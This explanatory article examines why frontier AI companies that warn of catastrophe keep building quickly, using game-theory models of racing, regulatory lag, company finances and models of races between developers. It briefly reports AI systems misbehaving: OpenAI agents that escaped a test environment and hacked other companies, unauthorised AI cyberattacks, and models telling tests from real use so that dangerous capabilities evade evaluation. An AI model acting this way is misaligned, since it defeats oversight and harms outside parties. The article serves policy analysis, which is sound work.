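# Competitive racing and slow government response as explanations of rapid frontier AI deployment

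## What needs explaining about the pace of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, called frontier developers, build them. At the end of 2026 the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Chinese companies such as Alibaba compete with them.

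Some leaders of frontier AI companies have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, yet they continue to build it quickly. Writers on the subject usually offer two explanations. One is racing, which means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a company would choose without competition. The other is regulatory lag, the delay between a technology's risks becoming known and binding rules taking effect. People often support both explanations by comparing AI to climate change, where policy also lagged behind warnings.

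The pace of frontier AI needs explaining only if it is really fast and the warnings about the technology are serious. Neither is obvious, since a chief executive's warning can also serve as advertising and a new model can be only a small change from the previous one.

### The warnings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In 2023 Elon Musk told Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and he founded xAI the same year. Amodei's estimate is a personal judgement, and his phrase does not specify how bad the outcome would be or how soon it would come.

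In September 2026 Amodei called on all frontier developers to adopt pacing voluntarily, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. By the autumn most leading American developers had endorsed slowing down in principle, and some had paused parts of their work.

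Scientists outside the companies have less to gain from such talk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP in December 2026 that trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, was like playing Russian roulette.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from over 100 experts, is more measured. It separates documented harms from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. It reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also finds that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. A reader who thinks Amodei's 1 in 4 is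 far too high can still find it odd that companies release products under those conditions.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents specify which safeguards particular dangerous capabilities call for, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary.

### The pace

Deployment means putting a model to use, either publicly, by releasing it to customers, or internally, by using it within the company, including for AI research. Some releases fall between the two. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted customers. That model has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than its sister model, Claude Fable 5.2.

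Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). They averaged roughly one model a week over the year and one every three or four days in those six weeks. The count exaggerates the pace because it includes small, cheap models as well as flagships. Still, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came out a day apart, on 9 and 10 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 then overtook Carbon at the top of an independent index that both companies cite, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The leaders are close enough that a company can lose first place by delaying a release for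 a few weeks.

A release count doesn't measure how much better the models get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures that with the time horizon, which is how long people need for the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cited a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which is about the same rate. They added that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. The gains came from work done after pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a large model.

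*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress stayed exponential for some capabilities, chiefly those where a computer can check the answer, but judgement lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

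Researchers disagree about how much the horizon numbers mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive and, if anything, the later growth more impressive.

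Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support his claim about the current level of ability. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas a model with a four-hour benchmark horizon ought to manage more than half. But the success rate had doubled in seven months, from 23% in March, so progress does not seem slow.

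Outsiders can usually test only what companies release, so the best evidence on internal deployment comes from a rare inspection, in which METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it counted models that Anthropic had trained but not released, three of them better than any the public had seen.

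The estimate is less certain than its decimal places make it look, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually low. It still matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached that point. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought the company probably had, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

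Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have also increased their spending, putting over $210 billion into capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion they forecast in January. The forecast fell slightly in October, when Microsoft cut $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity, not because it chose to hold back. Some of this money pays for ordinary cloud computing, so the totals are a loose measure of spending on frontier AI.

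Investors did not like this spending. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google and Meta fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion in a year. Continuing to spend while shareholders sell would be consistent with racing, but also with confidence in demand, as Amazon's cloud business had just grown 39%.

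### Two games

An externality is a cost that an actor's choice imposes on others, so the actor does not count it in full. If a developer's model helps criminals break into a hospital, the developer keeps the revenue and the hospital bears most of the loss. Even without competitors, a company would give too little weight to other people's losses and move too fast.

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here the parties are worse off by their own standards, even without counting the harm to the public.

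Suppose two companies, A and B, can each pace or race. The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-party game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other side does.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more point by racing than by pacing whatever B does, 4 instead of 3 if B paces and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had paced.

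Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The only stable outcome in this table is for both companies to race. If both pace, either one gains by switching to racing, and if only one races, the other gains by joining in. Promises do not help, because each company would gain by breaking its own. Part of the lone racer's 4 comes from free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without showing any. The rival's caution makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, and the racer also takes the rival's customers.

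The game changes if a lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the company that rushes ahead would itself suffer badly from an accident. It becomes an assurance game, in which each side does better by cooperating if and only if the other side cooperates too.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better to pace if B paces (3 against 2.5), but still does better to race if B races (2 against 1). The outcome is stable if both pace or both race, and which of these the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

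If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from pacing and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from racing. Pacing is therefore better for A only when *p* is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 2*p*, one point more than from pacing, so racing is better for A however much it trusts B.

Either table could describe an industry in which everyone races, but the remedies differ. In the assurance game, good evidence that the rival is pacing could be enough for a company to pace too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the companies need something that changes the payoffs, such as a rule that binds every competitor at once. If the rule takes 1.5 points from any company that races, a lone racer gets 2.5 and two racers get 0.5 each, so pacing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does.

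Much of the argument about racing depends on the lone racer's payoff, which nobody has measured. Executives' statements are poor evidence of it, because in both tables each company does better when its rival paces, so a chief executive would call for everyone to slow down in either case. The tables also simplify a lot. The real contest has more than two companies, they choose repeatedly, and none of the payoffs includes the public's losses.

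### Chesterman's three causes

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, gave a broader explanation of the gap between words and actions. He wrote it for the website Just Security in 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and republished it in January 2026 as a book chapter, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. He observed that principles and guidelines for AI had multiplied since about 2016, while companies released more powerful systems ever more quickly and cut back their safety teams. He attributed this gap to three causes.

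Power over AI has moved from public to private hands. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine-learning models. In 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. This shift shortened the path from research to product and left the decisions to firms that have to make a profit. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, adopted a "capped-profit" structure a little over three years later.

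Another reason governments are slow to regulate is that they fear driving innovation abroad, so they worry more about regulating too much than too little. Chesterman thinks this is rational for small countries, which have to accept the rules that larger ones make. He also points to a problem David Collingridge described half a century ago. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become costly and slow.

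The last is that global institutions handle collective action problems badly, with climate change as his main example. He would like an international agency for AI modelled on the one for nuclear energy, but he concedes that governments negotiated the nuclear agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, and that AI had produced nothing comparable.

The list does not include competition between companies, though he implies it when he remarks that companies have every incentive to release more powerful models with few guardrails. The fear of losing innovation to other countries also resembles a prisoner's dilemma between governments. Private ownership explains who decides but not why they choose speed, so his account is incomplete without racing or the ordinary profit motive.

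Some of this account is also out of date. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. The figure is the company's own, but it does not fit a simple story of shrinking safety teams. Chesterman expected that serious regulation would have to wait for a crisis unless the incentives changed. The missing shock has partly arrived, since AI systems carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in 2026. The American response so far is a voluntary accord between Trump and company chiefs, with several bills still in Congress. Later sections test each of the three causes.

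## Why do companies that warn about AI keep building it?

People inside and outside the industry give six main answers. A company can have several of these reasons, and its executives will stress the more flattering ones. The answers are still worth separating because they imply different behaviour when a rival slows down or a government proposes a rule.

### If we stop, the others won't

Developers often say that stopping alone would be futile because their rivals would continue, leaving the company behind and nobody safer. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories acknowledged no company could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive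 pressure". Amodei made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay, calling the trillions of dollars at stake "the trap". In Quartz's summary, he argued that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

The argument holds only if rivals would continue at about the same speed whatever the company does, their models would be at least as dangerous as the ones it would have built, and its restraint would not make them more careful.

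One episode from early 2026 supports the first premise. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But OpenAI only had to take over one customer, which is much easier than replacing a frontier developer's whole contribution to the field. If Anthropic closed its research labs, it would take time to put its staff and computers to new use, and the remaining companies, with one fewer close competitor, might feel able to spend longer on testing.

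Even if all three premises are true, they show only that it is useless for one company to stop alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI each continue because the other would, each predicts the other correctly, but neither has given a reason to refuse a joint slowdown. A company that sincerely believes the futility argument should want a limit that binds every competitor at once.

### When competition becomes a collective action problem

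In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, worked out when the futility argument holds. They start by noting that most industries don't race to the bottom on safety, even where speed is valuable. A drug company gains a lot by reaching the market first, but regulators, courts and customers penalize it for unsafe products.

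The usual pressures on companies to make safe products are arguably weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and regulators know little more than they do. Many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is able to pay.

Competition then makes matters worse if coming first is worth more than coming second and safety work takes time. A company that cuts its safety work moves ahead of its rivals, so they cut theirs to catch up. This can continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. The futility argument is most extreme in a case Askell and colleagues add in a footnote, where a company might build a system it considers worse than nothing, but only if it thinks a rival's winning system would be even worse for it.

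Their definition of a collective action problem requires only that each company finds restraint irrational given what it expects the others to do, so it covers the assurance game as well as the prisoner's dilemma. Such problems can be good for the public. In a price war, the companies lose and their customers gain, which is why antitrust law forbids companies to agree on prices. But a race that sacrifices safety harms both the companies and the public.

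Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and face clearer regulation. Some business research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to race.

Their condition for cooperation is a general version of the calculation in the assurance game above. Let *a* be a company's payoff if both sides pace, *b* if it paces alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. If it thinks the other side will pace with probability *p*, pacing is better when

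*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

When *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, this rearranges to

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

In the assurance game, a company's payoff was 3 if both it and its rival held back, 2.5 if it raced while its rival held back, 2 if both raced, and 1 if it held back while its rival raced. Holding back was therefore the better choice only if the company was more than two thirds sure that its rival would do the same.

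Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation easier. Trust raises *p*, and the other four change the payoffs: a larger gain from mutual restraint (*a*), a smaller loss from being the only one to hold back (*b*), a smaller gain from racing alone (*c*) and a worse outcome when everyone races (*d*). Moving any one of the four by half a point in the helpful direction lowers the confidence needed for cooperation from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, where *c* is 4, the same change makes no difference.

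Based on these factors, they suggest that companies correct exaggerated beliefs about how far their interests conflict, do safety research together, let outsiders inspect their work, and support rewards for meeting safety standards and penalties for missing them. They also note that self-regulation in the US nuclear power industry has a better reputation than in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator backs it with the power to impose sanctions.

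The model leaves a lot out, as the paper acknowledges. Real companies can be more or less careful, they can neglect safety without meaning to, and they may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. But real companies also deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a rival that breaks its promise, so a one-off game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. The paper also argues that close competition makes the problem worse, because a company can take the lead by cheating only a little. By that reasoning, companies were unlikely to show restraint in the autumn of 2026, when Google and Anthropic released flagship models a day apart.

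### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic is the best-known proponent of the second answer. It argues that a careful developer can do more good by competing than by staying out, because it can set norms that other companies copy, do safety research on the most capable models, and speak to lawmakers with more authority than a critic. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the founders telling prospective shareholders that they created the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

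This argument justifies building only if the company is more careful than its rivals, needs a place at the frontier to have influence, and does more good with that influence than the extra competition does harm. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei said the company's aim was a better industry, whether or not Anthropic was ahead. If Anthropic can improve the industry without being ahead, it has less need for a place at the frontier.

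There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. In June 2026 it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported, and by September several rivals had endorsed pacing development. But in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said the industry might have to pace development. The breach may have changed his mind more than anything Anthropic did.

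The problem with this argument is that a careful company gains influence by competing. Once it reaches the frontier, it becomes another close rival for everyone else, which Askell and colleagues' analysis implies makes restraint harder. It also risks losing its position if it slows down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus Anthropic gave investors before selling shares and concluded that the company would host outside evaluators on its own but would do the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry joined in.

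Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the race AI companies complain about is "their fault." He says they stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thinks they all gave in to the incentives, and that Anthropic stands out only because it talked most about safety.

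This is a serious objection to both answers so far. A company can't excuse its speed by pointing to competition that it helped keep unregulated, and influence over the law is a weak reason to keep building AI if the company used that influence to prevent laws.

The closest thing to a reply is that some companies have since supported government action on AI. Quartz reported that Amodei endorsed transparency laws and limits on chip exports in a January essay, citing California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early models. Altman says he has discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials, and that OpenAI helped write the employees' petition. But these steps came late, and laws that make companies disclose their safety practices don't limit how fast they build.

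Tegmark's counterfactual is also uncertain. Turning the voluntary commitments into law would probably have raised the minimum standard of testing, but companies that met it could still have raced. The objection also depends on how much the companies actually lobbied, and they did not all take the same position.

### The gains are worth the risk

The third answer is that advanced AI could do so much good that the danger is worth accepting. On listing day Amodei spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and of how AI could speed up medical progress, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If AI brings cures forward by a few years, delaying it would mean the deaths of people those cures would have saved. The argument also assumes that catastrophe is unlikely enough to justify the risk, and that waiting would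 not make it much less likely.

The last premise is the weakest, and Amodei himself rejects it. He wrote in September that slowing down could "greatly reduce" the risk if it gave developers even one or two more years and they used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

A rough calculation can compare building AI now with waiting two years. Let *V* be the value of a future in which AI goes well, and count a catastrophe as zero. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 4, Amodei's figure for things going really badly, building now is worth 0.75*V*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that waiting would cut the chance to 15% but give up two years of benefits worth *y* each. Waiting is then worth 0.85(*V* − 2*y*), which is more than 0.75*V* if the good future is worth more than 17 years of AI's benefits (*V* > 17*y*).

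Someone who counts only people alive today, many of them old or ill, could reasonably put *V* closer to that line than someone who counts future generations. Either way, large benefits are a good reason to build advanced AI eventually but a much weaker reason to build it as fast as possible. The people who would bear most of the loss have also not agreed to the gamble.

### The money depends on new models

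Anthropic's share sale is an unusually clear example of the fourth answer, that companies build because their finances require it. The company sold $81.3 billion of shares in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Moran reported that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025.

More than 80% of that revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This doesn't prove that a pause would wipe out most of the revenue, since customers might have stayed with older models if nothing better existed. But if the company paused, they could switch to better models from its rivals.

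Anthropic's costs are largely fixed. By the end of September, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Customers pay according to how much they use, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash and at risk of default. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

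Anthropic also warns investors in its IPO filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without this approach. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who teaches technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

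Going public both rewards a company for racing and helps it race. When Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that whichever of the two companies listed first would gain an immediate advantage in chips, data centres and talent.

Anthropic can answer that its shareholders have little power over it. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and as a public benefit corporation the company must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. After the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe: "We will not bend to either business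 or political pressure."

In the short run, the company could afford to keep that promise. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments against $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A pause of a few months would hurt the company but not ruin it. A pause of several years would be harder to sustain because, although the founders can outvote shareholders, the company would still have to pay suppliers under signed contracts.

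The need for revenue can't be the whole explanation either, since Google and Meta spend heavily on AI even though they have advertising businesses to fall back on.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics see no contradiction, because the warnings help the companies sell their products. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying out loud, and noted that it appeared on the same day as a product update. Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and a reputation for caution appeals to some buyers. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

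A second version of the criticism concerns regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would favour it. Regulation could plausibly favour a large company, because much of the cost of complying is the same regardless of a company's size. A $50 million compliance bill would be 0.3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and half the annual revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. But SB 53, one of the laws Amodei endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which makes it less likely that he was trying to burden small competitors.

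Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test of the claim that its warnings are advertising. The State of AI points out that Anthropic had talked about existential risk for years with little consequence, whereas a company is legally liable for the risks it describes to prospective shareholders. Anthropic spent 93 of 335 pages on risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while SpaceX spent 38 of more than 250.

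The liability also gives a company a reason to mention everything, so the length is weak evidence of what management believes. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The tone may be better evidence. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, apparently to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A company that used warnings mainly as marketing would be unlikely to soften them in the document it uses to sell shares.

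A desire for publicity also can't explain why people with nothing to sell give the same warnings, or why employees resign over these concerns. It may explain when and how forcefully a chief executive speaks, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real.

### Who ends up building

The last answer concerns who becomes a developer. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 and named it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, without the others' agreement. All of them want the best outcome for everyone, but their estimates of whether the action is good or bad contain errors. The person with the most optimistic estimate then decides for the whole group.

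The chance that someone takes a harmful action grows with the number of people who could take it, even if none of them is greedy, reckless or competing. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good, and acts if they think so. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people acts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 10% for one person, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

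As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each person give weight to the others' judgement, for instance by pooling information or deferring to what the group as a whole would choose. Someone who finds that nobody else wants to act should take that as evidence that they have made a mistake.

Applied to AI, the argument is that people who think the technology is too dangerous avoid or leave the companies, while those who remain think the risk is acceptable. This applies to employees as well as founders. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts how Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 and accused frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". When people like him leave, the remaining staff are, on average, slightly less worried about the risk.

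The selection is clearly incomplete, since one of Coxon's colleagues publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, and Amodei's estimate of 1 in 4 is also high. The curse could still affect both of them if they overestimate the benefits of building AI or the good their own presence does, because it depends on how they weigh all the benefits and harms together.

Developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are also not independent, and the probabilities above are too high. The curse is a better explanation of how the first company starts than of why a fifth one joins, because by then the fifth can say that its absence would change nothing.

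However, a single optimistic company can make the race worse for everyone. Askell and colleagues note that a company that underestimates the risk sees less harm in racing. More careful companies then expect it to race, so they have less trust in cooperation and hold back less themselves. One company's sincere optimism is therefore enough to make the futility argument true for the others.

### What each answer predicts

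Executives' statements are weak evidence of why their companies keep building AI, so their companies' behaviour is more useful. A company that builds only because its rivals do should slow down when they do, but one that is confident about the benefits has no reason to.

The table shows what each answer would imply if it were a company's only reason for building. The last column describes a situation that no frontier developer is in at the end of 2026. A "common rule" here means one that slows every competitor, since companies can support a weak rule for almost any reason.

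| Reason for building | After a rival slows | Response to a proposed common rule | When no rival is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futility | Slows too, if it can verify the rival's restraint and no other rival is close | Supports it | Slows down and does more safety work |
| Influence | Slows somewhat, since it can keep its place with less effort | Supports it and tries to shape it | Spends its lead on safety work |
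| Expected benefit | Continues | Opposes it unless the cut in risk is worth the delay | Continues at the speed it thinks best |
| Money | Continues and tries to win the rival's customers | Opposes it if it threatens revenue, but may accept it if rivals lose more | Releases models less often, but continues to seek growth |
| Publicity | Continues to build and presents itself as equally careful | Praises the idea and resists limits on its own products | Continues to build and warns less, with no competitor to stand out from |
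| Selection | Continues, unless the rival's decision changes its estimate of the risk | Opposes it as unnecessary | Continues at much the same speed |

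## Why does competition favour speed over safety?

The futility argument assumes that a company that spends longer on safety will fall behind one that doesn't. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have worked out when that is true, mostly with models in which each developer chooses once between speed and safety. Experiments and company records are needed to test whether real people and companies choose this way. The models help identify what makes a race dangerous, and so which remedies could help.

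### How a close rival makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions make no difference to this risk, because those teams never finish their AI.

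A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins and its AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, how much a team minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*, so that cutting corners makes up for its lower capability. It would then win and get about *s* − *D*. Overtaking is worthwhile when

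*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, and it has no reason to choose less. The risk of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The leader wins in both cases, so the follower affects the risk only by threatening to overtake. If two teams are equally capable and there is any enmity between them, they take no precautions.

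The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
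|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

It is simplest to see why more teams raise the risk when no team has any information. If a team trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The lower safety hurts the team only if it wins, and each of *n* teams wins one time in *n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With more rivals, a team is less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care.

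However, extra teams make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, because they can't tell when a small cut in safety would put them ahead. They suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They also say that keeping capabilities secret can help in some conditions, although it makes trust harder to build.

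### When it helps to know a rival's capability

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

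exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* measures the race's decisiveness. When *m* is 1, a state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time. When *m* is 5, it wins 82% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the earlier model, in which the higher score always wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

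Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. When states learn that one is far ahead, they compete less, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader can be more careful. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive.

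The atomic bomb is a historical case where better information would have removed a reason to hurry. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

Some proposals would have frontier developers disclose the capabilities of their unreleased models. Disclosure could make close rivals less careful if the race is decisive, meaning that a small lead settles it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which seems a fair description of frontier models. But first place has changed hands often enough in 2026 to suggest that a small lead doesn't settle the race, in which case disclosure should help.

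The paper also covers a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk too. This race is more dangerous because each state benefits from the other's precautions and is tempted to free ride on them.

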